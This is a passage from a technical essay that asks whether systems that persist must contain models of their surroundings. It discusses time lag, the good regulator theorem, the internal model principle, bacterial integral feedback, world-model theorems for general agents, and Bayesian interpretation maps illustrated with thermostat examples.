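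Variation in the lag matters when readings have no timestamps. If *a* is 1.2 and a reading of 2 might be one minute old or three, the present deviation, before counting the controller's own actions, might be 2.4 or 3.46. The controller could compare each possible age with what its earlier actions should have produced, and judge which age is more likely. That would be recognisable as inference, but the controller would need it because the lag is uncertain, and step 4 does not mention that uncertainty.

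The same distinction holds for advance notice. If the notice varies but each signal shows how long the controller has, a memory and a timer are enough. But if the signal shows only that a push will come at some point in the next five minutes, no buffer helps, because the push hasn't happened yet and the controller can't find out when it will.

In that case, the controller must choose each action so that the system survives whether or not the push arrives in that minute. If the push has size P, the two possible results are P apart, and both must fit in a viable set 8 wide. The system can therefore always survive a push of up to 8. It only has to record that a signal has arrived, shift its state to one side and hold it there until the push comes. A two-position switch is enough memory for this, and the controller needs no estimate of which minute is most likely.

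If the push is larger than 8, no controller can guarantee survival. Countering a push of 10 too early kills the system, as does doing nothing when it arrives, so the controller has to guess the minute. Probabilities now matter, and the best policy is to act in the minute when a push most often comes. But this policy needs only a timer with a fixed setting. The setting could evolve through natural selection, without any individual having to update anything.

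An observer could say that the timer embodies a belief about when pushes come. Whether that description is useful is a separate question, which also arises for systems with no lag. Variation in the lag can make memory, and sometimes a clock, necessary, but it does not by itself make the system weigh evidence.

### Steering with delay and warning

People have both latency and advance notice, and a steering game can change each separately. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, had players follow a winding trail down a screen with a steering wheel, as a mountain biker would. The players' error stayed where it was unless they corrected it, so *a* was 1. For this case, the theory gives a worst error of at least

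max(0, T) + 1/(2ᴿ − 1)

in units of the largest disturbance per time step. T is the net delay, which is latency minus advance notice, and R is the number of bits the control loop can carry in each step.

Four people did the delay test. The experimenters varied the delay T from −0.8 to +0.4 seconds, showing more of the trail ahead for negative values and delaying the effect of the wheel for positive ones. Separately, they limited the wheel to between 1 and 7 bits. In a third condition they combined the two so that a finer wheel was also slower, from 1 bit with 0.2 seconds of extra warning to 7 bits with 0.1 seconds of delay. Each setting lasted 30 seconds, and they discarded the data from the first 10, when the player was still adjusting.

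The error with both handicaps was roughly the sum of the errors with each alone, after allowing for the error that players made without any handicap. As the theory predicts, players with both handicaps made the smallest errors at a compromise between the fastest setting and the finest one.

An earlier demonstration of the same game shows more clearly how much warning a player needs. In *WheelCon*, Liu, Nakahira and colleagues (2018) let one player see the trail one second ahead, then shortened the view in steps until the player could see only the trail behind. The error hardly changed until the warning fell to 0.3 seconds, and then rose in a nearly straight line. The natural explanation is that this player needed about 0.3 seconds to see and respond, so any more warning was unnecessary. The error also rose steadily with added delay in the wheel.

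The earlier study had only one player, and its settings only ever got harder, so tiredness could account for some of that rise. The later study had more players, but still only four. Both give fair support for the delay term when *a* is 1, where each extra unit of delay adds the same amount of error. Neither tests the more dangerous case, when *a* is above 1 and the error is predicted to grow faster and faster as delay increases. Nakahira and colleagues mention balancing a stick as a task where delay could cause growing swings.

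The experiments also don't show that players predicted the state. Liu and colleagues point out that a very simple rule achieves the smallest possible worst-case error in this game. The player responds to each change in the trail by turning the wheel once, by the same amount in the opposite direction. A player who can see the disturbance itself doesn't have to work out how much of an old error remains.

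Mountain biking involves both kinds of lag, since riders can see a bend coming but usually feel a bump only after hitting it. In another part of the experiment, a motor jolted the wheel to imitate bumps. The error with bumps and bends together resembled the sum of the errors with each alone, which suggests that fast reflexes and slower planning worked largely independently. But the correlation between that sum and the measured error was 0.57, so the sum accounted for only about a third of the variation.

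Nakahira and colleagues also use the theory to explain why nerves differ. A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which carry more information but more slowly. Speed matters more than information when there is a net delay, and less when there is warning to spare. The nerve from the balance organs has about 20,000 fibres, each around 3 thousandths of a millimetre across, and helps to steady the eyes about 10 milliseconds after the head moves. The optic nerve has about a million fibres a fifth as wide, and the visual loop takes about 100 milliseconds.

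Readers can see the difference by holding up a hand. If the hand moves from side to side, it starts to blur at one or two cycles a second. If the head shakes instead, the still hand looks sharp up to much higher speeds, because the balance organs correct the eyes without the delay of visual processing. The contrast between the nerves fits the theory, but it is likely also due to the optic nerve having to carry a whole image, while the balance organs only have to signal how the head is moving.

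### Microbes that prepare in advance

Single cells also use early signs of change. When *Escherichia coli* enters a mammal's gut, its surroundings warm up before they run low on oxygen. In 2008 Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie reported that warming alone changed the activity of many of its genes in the same direction as a loss of oxygen did. They then grew the bacteria in conditions where warmth came before *more* oxygen, and the link between the two responses soon weakened. This makes it unlikely that the responses overlap simply because warmth and low oxygen require the same proteins.

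Amir Mitchell and colleagues found a similar pattern with sugars in 2009. In the gut, *E. coli* usually encounters lactose before maltose. Lactose partly switched on the genes for using maltose, but maltose had no such effect on the lactose genes. Cells that had already been exposed to lactose did better when maltose arrived. The early response disappeared in bacteria that had lived for many generations on lactose without maltose following it.

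These bacteria respond to a signal before the event that follows it, without needing a timer or a separate memory. A cell that responds to lactose by making maltose proteins still has those proteins after the lactose is gone. Its body stores the signal for a limited time, as the brick wall stores heat. If the cell stops making the proteins, each division halves the number per cell, so only an eighth remain after three divisions. A memoryless switch can therefore handle a varying lag, as long as the event comes before too few of the proteins remain.

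A daily clock can cover a longer time lag. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, have an internal clock that keeps running in constant light. Changes between light and dark can reset it, so the clock lets the cell use one sunrise to anticipate the next, about a day ahead. In 2004 Mark Woelfle and colleagues grew strains with working clocks alongside strains whose clocks they had disrupted. The strains with working clocks outcompeted the others when light and dark alternated, but had no such advantage in constant light. Among strains with clocks of different speeds, those whose period most closely matched the light-dark cycle competed best.

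The result in constant light rules out the explanation that the disrupted strains were just unhealthy. The clock was useful only when there was a regular change to prepare for. The experiment shows that keeping time can help a cell compete, but it doesn't show whether a cell without a clock would have died out if it had no rivals.

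## Whether a regulator must contain a model

A controller that uses prediction to compensate for a delay needs a value for *a*, the factor by which deviations grow each minute. A thermostat contains no such number and still keeps a room warm. Steps 1 to 4 therefore leave open whether a persisting agent contains a model, although step 5 assumes that it does.

People who want to close this gap often cite a theorem from Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, and readers still dispute whether it proves the claim in its title.

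### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The theorem concerns a single round of a game. The system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator sees the state and responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Ashby's game with pushes of 1 to 6, in which the regulator can do nothing or subtract 3, has this form.

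Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator that is as good as possible and not needlessly complex always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. They called such a regulator a model of the system because the system's state determines its response.

The proof works because mixing responses raises the entropy of the outcome. If all six pushes are equally likely, the best regulator leaves pushes of 1 to 3 alone and subtracts 3 from the others. The outcome is then 1, 2 or 3, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. Suppose the regulator instead tosses a coin to decide whether to subtract 3 from a push of 4. Half the time the outcome is 1, which a push of 1 also produces. The other half it is 4, which no other push produces, so the entropy rises to 1.86 bits. In general, a regulator that mixes two responses with different outcomes can lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose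 outcome is already more common overall.

A best regulator can still mix responses that have the same outcome, and the theorem excludes such regulators only because they are needlessly complex. In a room with two identical heaters, a thermostat that picks one at random keeps the room just as warm as one that always uses the left heater. But the state does not determine which heater it picks, so it is not a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. They showed that there is always some best regulator that is a model, which is weaker than the title's claim that every good regulator is one.

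Being a model also requires very little here. Squeezing a spring-loaded door shut is the same response to every state and leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so it counts as a perfect regulator and a model of the door.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary thermostats either. Its regulator responds only to the disturbance, not to the outcome, like a heater controlled by an outdoor thermometer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that a room thermostat regulates without modelling anything and falls outside the theorem. The commenter also objected that a low-entropy outcome need not be a good one. The post's author conceded that the setup is a toy model.

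### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth (2021) wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that Conant and Ashby's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He repaired the theorem in two stages.

In the first stage, the regulator no longer sees the state itself, only an observation that carries information about it, and it tries to maximize average payoff instead of minimizing entropy. If two observations give the same probabilities for the state, the same actions are best after both. An optimal regulator with no needless variation therefore behaves as if it worked out these probabilities and acted on them alone. Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also held for entropy, where a choice made after one observation can affect which choice is best after another, but *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves that it does.

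These results describe only how the regulator's responses depend on its inputs. A printed list that pairs each observation with an action would satisfy them, even though it calculates no probabilities.

In the second stage, the regulator has to store information before it knows which task it will face. For example, suppose three readings arrive during the evening from the seedling room, whose window is sometimes open, with the same probabilities as in the example of Bayes' rule. At midnight the gardener learns how unpleasant it is outside, and so how likely an open window has to be to justify going out to close it. The threshold is 1 per cent on a mild night, 10 per cent in rain and 50 per cent in a snowstorm.

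| Cold readings out of three | Probability that the window is open | Worth going out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | never |
| 1 | 2.7% | on a mild night |
| 2 | 31% | on a mild night or in rain |
| 3 | 88% | always |

If every night brought a snowstorm, the gardener would only have to remember whether all three readings were cold, which takes one bit. When the weather can be any of the three kinds, the gardener has to remember the number of cold readings, which takes two bits. The order of the readings never matters. The stored number corresponds exactly to the probability that the window is open.

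Wentworth proved that a regulator must contain a model if four conditions hold. First, the regulator makes the best possible decisions. Second, some information arrives early, so the regulator has to store it until the decision. Third, the regulator stores no more than it needs. Fourth, later information determines the task, and the possible tasks are varied enough that whenever two early observations give different probabilities for the state, at least one task calls for different actions. The stored information is then equivalent to the probabilities of the states. If the regulator stored more than it needed, someone could still work out the probabilities from what it stored.

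This is a much better argument for having a model, though the model can be as simple as a counter that runs from 0 to 3. The argument depends mostly on the condition that the system has many tasks. A system with advance notice must store something, but it may need only a single bit if it has just one task to prepare for.

### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a separate result from control engineering, the *internal model principle*. It applies to a controller that must bring an error to exactly zero despite a class of disturbances, and keep doing so if the system's properties change slightly. Such a controller must respond to the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

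The simplest case is a disturbance that never changes. In the one-variable system, let *a* be 1 and let the disturbance be 2 every minute. A proportional controller with an action of −0.5 times the state settles at an error of 4, because only there does its action reach the −2 it takes to cancel the disturbance. Now add an *integrator*, a stored number that keeps a running total of past errors:

action = −0.5 × state − stored value

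next stored value = stored value + 0.1 × state

The stored value keeps changing until the state is zero. At that point the action must still be −2, so the stored value must be 2.

| Minute | State, proportional rule | State, with integrator | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 3.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 2.75 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.46 | 2.01 |
| 20 | 4.00 | −0.06 | 2.01 |

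A designer who knew the disturbance beforehand could build in a constant action of −2 instead. If the disturbance then changed to 3, this fixed action would leave an error again, whereas the integrator would move to 3 by itself. The integrator is a copy of the disturbance in the sense that both stay constant when there is no error. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls once a day, the controller would need a component that oscillates once a day.

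A system can persist with a nonzero error. If the viable set runs from −5 to 5, the proportional rule keeps the system alive indefinitely at 4, and the integrator is unnecessary. The integrator can even be the worse choice if the viable set is narrower. With a viable set from −3 to 3, the controller with the integrator lets the state reach 3.3 after three minutes, so the system dies before the error returns to zero. A proportional rule with an action of −1 times the state keeps the system alive, because the state rises only to 2 and stays there.

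An integrator can matter for survival when a disturbance slowly grows large. Suppose the disturbance rises from 0 to 10 at 0.01 a minute, and the viable set runs from −4 to 4. A proportional rule is stable only if it multiplies the state by less than 2, so its error ends up above 5, outside the viable set. An integrator tracks the disturbance and keeps the error at about 0.1. The system needs a record of the disturbance's size here because its state cannot vary enough within the viable set to indicate it.

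### Integral feedback in a bacterium

Integrators existed in living cells before engineers built them, and *E. coli* has one. The bacterium swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction. When it swims towards more of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, it tumbles less often and so keeps going that way. If the concentration of attractant then stays constant, the cell returns to its original tumbling rate within minutes, whatever the concentration is.

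The cell's receptors control the tumbling, and their activity depends both on the attractant and on small chemical tags called methyl groups. Attractant makes the receptors less active, and methyl groups make them more active. One enzyme adds the tags at a steady rate, and another removes them only from active receptors. In a simplified form,

change in methylation = rate of adding − rate of removal × activity

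Methylation stops changing only when activity equals the rate of adding methyl groups divided by the rate of removing them. The attractant doesn't appear in that ratio, so activity always returns to the same value. Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model of this kind in 1997. Two years later, Uri Alon and colleagues altered the amounts of the proteins involved. This changed the cells' usual tumbling rate and the time they took to adapt, but the cells still returned almost exactly to the rate they had before the attractant was added.

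In 2000, Tau-Mu Yi, Yun Huang, Melvin Simon and John Doyle showed that this model contains an integrator. Methylation accumulates the difference between the receptors' activity and its resting value, just as the stored number accumulates error. They also argued that a cell needs integral feedback to adapt exactly and to keep doing so when protein levels vary.

After the cell has adapted, its methylation level corresponds to the attractant concentration and cancels the attractant's effect. The cell thus contains a model in the engineers' sense, but this is weak evidence about what a cell needs to persist. The feedback regulates a signal so that the cell can keep detecting changes at any background level. Mutants that can't follow an attractant still grow in a well-stirred flask of nutrients. Even normal cells adapt less exactly to some attractants, such as serine.

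### What the principle assumes

The proofs of the internal model principle use several assumptions that people rarely mention when they cite it. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restated a general version by Wonham and a later co-author, Hepburn, and found four:

1. The environment runs by itself, unaffected by the controller, and the controller observes only the system it controls.
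2. From any starting point, the system eventually reaches its target states and stays in them.
3. Once the system is there, the controller's own changes of state no longer depend on what it observes.
4. In the long run, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the system and the controller.

In their definition, a controller is a model of something if every state of that thing corresponds to a state of the controller, and the correspondence holds as both change. Several states of the thing may correspond to the same controller state, so the model can be a simplified copy. The first three assumptions make the controller a model of the environment, the controlled system and the controller itself, taken together. The fourth is needed to make it a model of the environment alone, and Baltieri and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify in practice.

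The third assumption matters more for persistence. The integrator satisfies it because its stored value stops changing when the error is zero. But Baltieri and colleagues note that it fails when there is noise and the target is a range of states, since the controller has to keep reacting to hold the state within the range. A system that must persist is usually in this situation. With *a* at 2 and unpredictable disturbances of up to 1, a controller that stopped responding as soon as the state was viable could lose the system within three minutes.

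They also proved that any model of this kind can be interpreted as a set of beliefs. Each state of the controller stands for the belief that the environment is in one of the states matched to it. As the environment changes, the controller moves to the state that stands for the correct new belief, so this interpretation is consistent with a form of Bayes' rule that uses possibilities instead of probabilities.

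However, in this reading, the belief after an observation does not depend on what was observed. In the example, a stored value of 2 represents the belief that the disturbance is 2, and this value does not change while the error is zero. The controller responded to evidence while it was settling, but the theorem applies only afterwards. Virgo and colleagues' own theorem does not require the controller to settle, and is about how an observer can interpret a regulator, not what is inside it.

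### Agents that can reach many goals

More recent theorems from AI research start from assumptions about what an agent can achieve. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) shows that anyone who can watch a sufficiently capable agent choose between goals can reconstruct how its environment works.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals such as "reach this state, then take that action, then reach another state", including goals that offer a choice between several such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth n, the agent must succeed with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the highest possible probability, and it must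 not choose its actions at random. If p is the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, an observer can then estimate p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If p is one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0075 for goals of depth 10,001.

The proof infers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a heater warms the room by a degree on 80 per cent of attempts. An observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. The agent can press a red button and then have the heater work at most k times in ten attempts, or press a blue button and have it work more than k times. A perfect agent presses the blue button when k is 7 or less and the red button when k is 8 or more. From this switch, the observer can infer that the heater works about eight times in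 ten. Richens and colleagues conclude that the agent's policy contains the information needed to simulate its environment. An observer can extract that information by querying the agent, but the theorem doesn't show how the agent stores it.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the result to agents that randomise their actions, provided δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons achieves at least half the best possible success rate, so we could learn nothing from an agent that met only a weaker requirement. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The number of such goals grows much more slowly with depth, and the error of the estimate falls faster.

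The theorem of Cifuentes holds even if the agent sees nothing useful, because the goals refer to the true states of the environment and the agent can meet a goal without ever finding out that it has. The agent needs competence only to choose the right button at the start. After pressing it, the agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying environment. Cifuentes also suspects that the result might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, because moving at random would then no longer be the best method.

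Both theorems require competence at *every* goal in a large set. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes competence only on average. Suppose the better of two bets wins 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent. An agent that falls 2 per cent short of the best possible success rate can choose the worse bet at most 3 per cent of the time. A small average shortfall therefore limits the share of wrong bets, except when the two bets are so evenly matched that choosing the worse one barely lowers the success rate. If the agent sees the true state and bets on many attempts at a time, its choices again reveal the environment's probabilities, with a small average error.

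For an agent that sees only part of its environment, Nayebi considers bets on what the agent would observe after a given series of actions. An agent with a low average shortfall must have a memory that distinguishes between histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets. Bets at even odds show only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. An observer has to offer a range of odds to recover the probability itself.

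Nayebi says explicitly that whether an agent needs a model depends on its tasks. Goals that involve only one attempt don't require an accurate model, and if one outcome is nearly always right, an agent can do very well by always betting on it. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction that its tasks never test.

### What memory has to hold

In the theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Cifuentes, the rules of the environment are always the same. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that may be in any one of several environments and isn't told which. Suppose that a state looks the same in two environments, that any nearly optimal agent is likely to pass through it, and that every action that is good there in one environment is clearly worse in the other. The paper proves that if an agent is close enough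 to optimal in both environments, its memory at that state must differ between them, at least statistically.

This quantifies the point about advance notice, that a memoryless controller must fail when two situations look the same but need different actions. If the two environments share even one good action, the theorem does not show that a controller must tell them apart, however much they differ otherwise. To show that memory also contains a local model of the environment, Yamin and colleagues must further assume that the memory is sufficient to predict the value of a range of one-step test goals.

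A test of the theorem used a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is at the upper or the lower end, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent can find out whether they are swapped only by trying one. Guessing at the fork and sticking to the guess would succeed half the time. The table gives average success rates over eight training runs.

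| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Sees its last few states and actions | 88% |
| Network with a lasting memory of states | 75% |
| Network with a lasting memory of states and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
| Lasting memory, and told whether the controls are swapped | 78% |

Yamin and colleagues also tried to tell from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. When an agent first arrived at the fork, their guesses were no better than chance, as expected. After it had tried one direction and come back, they were right at least 97 per cent of the time for the agents with memory, but only half the time for the agent without memory.

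That second result strongly supports the theorem. The success rates are harder to interpret, because the theorem doesn't explain why the agent without memory did worse than guessing. Yamin and colleagues attribute its poor performance to conflicting training signals. The networks with lasting memory had a training problem too, since one of them failed 22 per cent of the time even when told the answer.

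### Persisting is one task

All these theorems assume an agent that is competent at many tasks, or in several environments that demand different actions. A system that persists has only one task, staying in its viable set, and its success at that task can reveal almost nothing about how the system or its surroundings work.

For example, the controller that subtracts 3 when the state is above zero and adds 3 otherwise keeps the state within 4 of zero whether *a* is 1.5, as before, or anything else between 0 and 1.5. It is a perfect agent for this task in every one of these systems, and querying it could never reveal which one it is in.

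The width of the viable set determines how much a successful controller has to reflect the system. Let the viable set run from −w to w, and let u be the controller's action when the state is at the upper edge, w. To survive the worst disturbance from there, *a* × w + u must lie within w − 1 of zero. Anyone who sees u can therefore conclude that *a* is within

1 − 1/w

of −u/w. When w is 4, this is 0.75 either way, which gives the range from 0 to 1.5. When w is 1.1, it is only 0.09, and when w is 1, the controller has to match *a* exactly. A single task can thus require an accurate match between the controller and the system, if it leaves almost no room for error. Even then, the match can consist of one fixed number in a memoryless rule, which natural selection or a designer could have set.

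The theorem of Richens and colleagues also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which fits living things badly because it rules out death. The observer's bets are about what happens when the agent repeats an action many times, and an agent can't do that with an action that might kill it. One could apply the theorem only to viable states and the actions that are safe in them, but it would then not require the agent to know about the dangers it has to avoid.

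A fixed routine can also make the environment much simpler to model. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, describe a hidden coin that an agent can either toss again or leave as it is, getting an unreliable reading of it each time. A full model needs infinitely many states, because the agent may leave the coin alone for any length of time and each new reading changes the probability of heads. If a controller always tosses the coin again after leaving it alone once or twice, five states are enough to predict everything that happens between that controller and the coin, plus one to mark actions it never takes. The controller has only three states. An organism with fixed habits may likewise need to cope with only a small part of what its surroundings could do.

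Some organisms come close to meeting the theorems' premises. An animal may pass a stream in the morning and a cave at noon, before it knows whether thirst or a storm will be the danger that evening. Its later needs play the same role as the midnight weather in the seedling room, and if it has to choose well every time, it must remember whatever could matter for any of them. A bird that hides food faces the problem that Yamin and colleagues describe, because two trees can look the same from a branch and only memory can distinguish the one with food in it. It is reasonable to infer that animals like these have a model because they persist, although they need only choose well enough, not optimally.

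A thermostat doesn't meet these premises, and there is little sign that a SAR11 bacterium does. Both can persist with a few fixed responses to their own condition. For such systems, what goes out of date in step 5 is the rule they follow.

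## When a reactive system can be read as making inferences

A fixed rule can make a system look as if it were reasoning. Step 4 is the stronger claim that even a purely reactive agent *must* act as if it were making inferences.

"Making inferences" can mean at least three things. The first is that the system *computes a posterior*, meaning that some process inside it combines a prior probability with evidence, by Bayes' rule or something close to it. The second is that the system's states *carry information* about its actual surroundings, which is a statistical fact about the two. A tree's rings carry information about past summers in this sense, though the tree calculates nothing. The third is that an observer can consistently *read the states as beliefs*. The words "as if" in step 4 fit the third meaning best, since they leave the mechanism open.

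### Interpretation maps

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, worked out when a machine can consistently be read as making inferences. The machine has a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule, possibly involving chance, for how each input changes its state. The observer supplies a model of some hidden quantity, including how it changes and how likely it makes each input. The observer also supplies an *interpretation map*, which assigns each state of the machine a belief, in the form of probabilities for the hidden quantity. The reading is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input.

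One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails. The observer supposes that the tosses all come from one of two coins, one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 25 per cent of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the number on the counter. The same reasoning works for coins that land heads 90 and 10 per cent of the time, but the odds change by a factor of nine. The table gives the probability of the coin that favours heads, starting from even odds.

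| Counter | Coins of 75% and 25% | Coins of 90% and 10% | Two identical coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 50% |

Each column is a consistent reading of the same counter. The last one is trivial, because there is nothing to learn and the belief never changes. Every machine has such a reading. According to Virgo and colleagues, the machine's workings can't determine which reading is correct, though something outside it might, such as what its designer intended.

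A consistent belief can also be false. If someone enters heads and tails into the counter from a printed list, the beliefs in the table still update consistently, but they carry no information about any coin.

A system's state can also carry a lot of information about its input even if the system can be interpreted as making inferences only in a trivial way. Suppose a thermostat's switch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up in the wrong position after any temperature reading. If cold and warm readings are equally common, the switch's position carries about 0.99 bits of information about the latest reading. But Bayes' rule allows only one conclusion from a given belief and input, and here the same input can leave the switch in either position, so both positions must stand for the same belief. The 2021 paper proves that only trivial interpretations exist for any finite machine in which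 every input can lead from every state to every other. Real switches and molecules make occasional errors, so exact interpretations are fragile. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference but did not derive them.

A memoryless system's new state depends only on its latest input, so the belief assigned to that state can't reflect earlier inputs. Such an assignment is consistent only under a model in which earlier inputs stop mattering once the latest one has arrived.

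That is why an observer had to read the memoryless thermostat in the seedling room as starting from the same 10 per cent chance of an open window every time. The assumption makes sense if someone decides afresh each night whether to leave the window open. If the window stays open for weeks, the reading is still consistent, but it attributes beliefs that ignore evidence a good reasoner would use. A memoryless system can therefore still be read as making inferences, but its lack of memory limits what those inferences can be about.

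### A theorem about regulators

The 2025 theorem by Virgo and colleagues, whose definition of a regulating set appeared earlier, connects these beliefs with survival. It uses possibilities instead of probabilities, so a belief is a set of environment states that is supposed to include the actual one.

Each minute, the system acts according to its state, the environment changes and produces a reading, and the reading changes the system's state. To update a belief correctly, one takes each environment state in the old belief, works out what would follow from the action, and discards any result that would have produced a different reading. The new belief must include every state that is still possible, but it may also include others, because the theorem allows a system to forget.

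Now take any set R of pairs, each consisting of a system state and an environment state. To each system state, assign the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in R. The theorem is that R is a regulating set exactly when

1. at least one system state has a belief that includes some environment state,
2. the beliefs always update correctly, and
3. every belief implies that the system's goal is met, which here means that the system is viable.

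A simple thermostat shows what this involves. The temperature of a room can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the seedlings in it survive only at 2 and 3. Each minute, the temperature rises by 1 if the setting is "heating" and falls by 1 if it is "off", within those limits. The thermostat has no memory and switches to heating when it reads 2 or less and off when it reads more. Four pairs of setting and temperature are viable.

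| Present pair | Next pair | Is the next pair viable? |
|---|---|---|
| heating, 2 | off, 3 | yes |
| off, 3 | heating, 2 | yes |
| heating, 3 | off, 4 | no |
| off, 2 | heating, 1 | no |

The pairs (heating, 2) and (off, 3) lead to each other, and the other two lead straight out of the viable set, so the only regulating set consists of these first two pairs. "Heating" can therefore be read as the belief that the temperature is 2, and "off" as the belief that it is 3.

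Suppose the thermostat is heating, which stands for the belief that the temperature is 2. This belief implies that heating will raise the temperature to 3 and that the next reading will be 3. That reading switches the thermostat off, and "off" stands for the belief that the temperature is 3, so the update is correct. If the reading were 1 instead, it would contradict the old belief and leave no possibilities. The rule would then permit any new belief, just as any conclusion follows from a contradiction in logic. The belief that the temperature is 2 and the belief that it is 3 both also imply that the seedlings are alive.

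To prove this in general, suppose the system is in state x and its belief includes the environment state y, which means that the pair (x, y) is in R. One minute later they are in states x′ and y′. If the dynamics never leave R, then (x′, y′) is also in R, which means that the belief assigned to x′ includes y′. Since this holds for every pair in R, the new belief includes every environment state that could follow from the old belief, given the reading, and so the updating is correct. The same steps in reverse show that if the updating is correct, the dynamics never leave R. The other two conditions translate directly. R contains a pair exactly when some belief includes an environment state, and every pair in R is viable exactly when every belief implies that the goal is met.

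This proof does not use time lag. Virgo and colleagues treat the order of acting and sensing as a modelling choice that could be reversed with small changes. If readings arrive late, an observer can count the ones in transit as part of the environment's state, and the theorem still applies. The conclusion of step 4 therefore holds for any system the theorem covers, but the reason given there is unnecessary.

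Lag can still affect what the beliefs are about, because it can force a system to have more states. For example, the two-position switch that waits for a push due within five minutes has a "waiting" position, which can be read as the belief that a push is coming.

The theorem covers deterministic systems that stay viable forever. To apply it to a system that stays viable only for a limited time, an observer can include a clock in the environment's state and count every state after a chosen time as viable. The theorem also applies when the goal concerns only the system's own condition, such as its body temperature. Virgo and colleagues conclude informally that anything that regulates itself well must have a model of its environment, in the sense that an observer can attribute one to it.

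The observer has to decide what counts as the system, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. If hardier seedlings can survive at all four temperatures, the same thermostat has several regulating sets. With the original two pairs, "heating" can still be read as the belief that the temperature is 2. Adding (heating, 1) and (off, 4) gives another regulating set, in which "heating" can be read as "1 or 2". The largest regulating set contains all eight pairs, so "heating" can only be read as "anything from 1 to 4" and gives no information about the temperature.

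The middle choice also involves forgetting. If the temperature is 1 or 2 and the room is heated, a reading of 2 shows that it is now exactly 2. But the thermostat stays in "heating", so the belief attributed to it is still "1 or 2".

### The doorstop, the detective and the timer

Virgo and colleagues treat a doorstop, which works by staying in place, as a regulator with a single state. Only one belief can therefore be attributed to it, that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set. This belief never needs to change because the environment never leaves that set. At the other extreme is a detective who gathers clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect remains. The detective's state changes with the evidence, and one would expect the attributed beliefs to match what the detective actually knows about the case.

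Virgo and colleagues use the doorstop to explain that every regulator can have a model, even though many seem to work without one, because the model may be trivial. For the same reason, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice to always begin designing a regulator by building a model. They don't offer a way to separate the trivial parts of an interpretation from the rest.

The thermostat in the small room seems to lie between these extremes, but it is closer to the doorstop than it looks. Suppose a timer replaces it, alternating between heating and off every minute whatever the temperature. If it starts by heating at 2, it goes through the same two pairs as the thermostat, so it has the same regulating set and the same attributed beliefs. The thermometer contributes nothing to those beliefs, because each reading is already implied by the previous belief and action. (Baltieri and colleagues found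 the same limitation in the beliefs they derived from the internal model principle.)

The two devices differ only outside the regulating set. If someone opens the door and the temperature falls to 1 while the heater is on, the thermostat keeps heating until it reaches 3. The timer heats the room to 2, switches off, lets it fall back to 1, and repeats this for ever.

A little unpredictability changes the result. Suppose that in any minute the temperature may stay where it is instead of moving. The thermostat still keeps the room at 2 or 3. When it heats at 2, the temperature either rises to 3 or stays at 2, and the next reading produces the right setting in both cases. "Heating" still stands for the belief that the temperature is 2, but this belief now leaves two possibilities for the next minute, and the reading decides between them. The timer can fail, because it switches off after a minute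 of heating even if the temperature has stayed at 2. (The theorem excludes chance, but one can treat the list of minutes in which the temperature won't move as a hidden part of the environment.)

In this room, the beliefs start to depend on readings at the same point as survival does. More generally, if readings never affect which state comes next within the regulating set, a copy of the system that receives no readings could persist there equally well. The attributed beliefs are then no evidence that the system needs to observe anything.

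### The Watt governor

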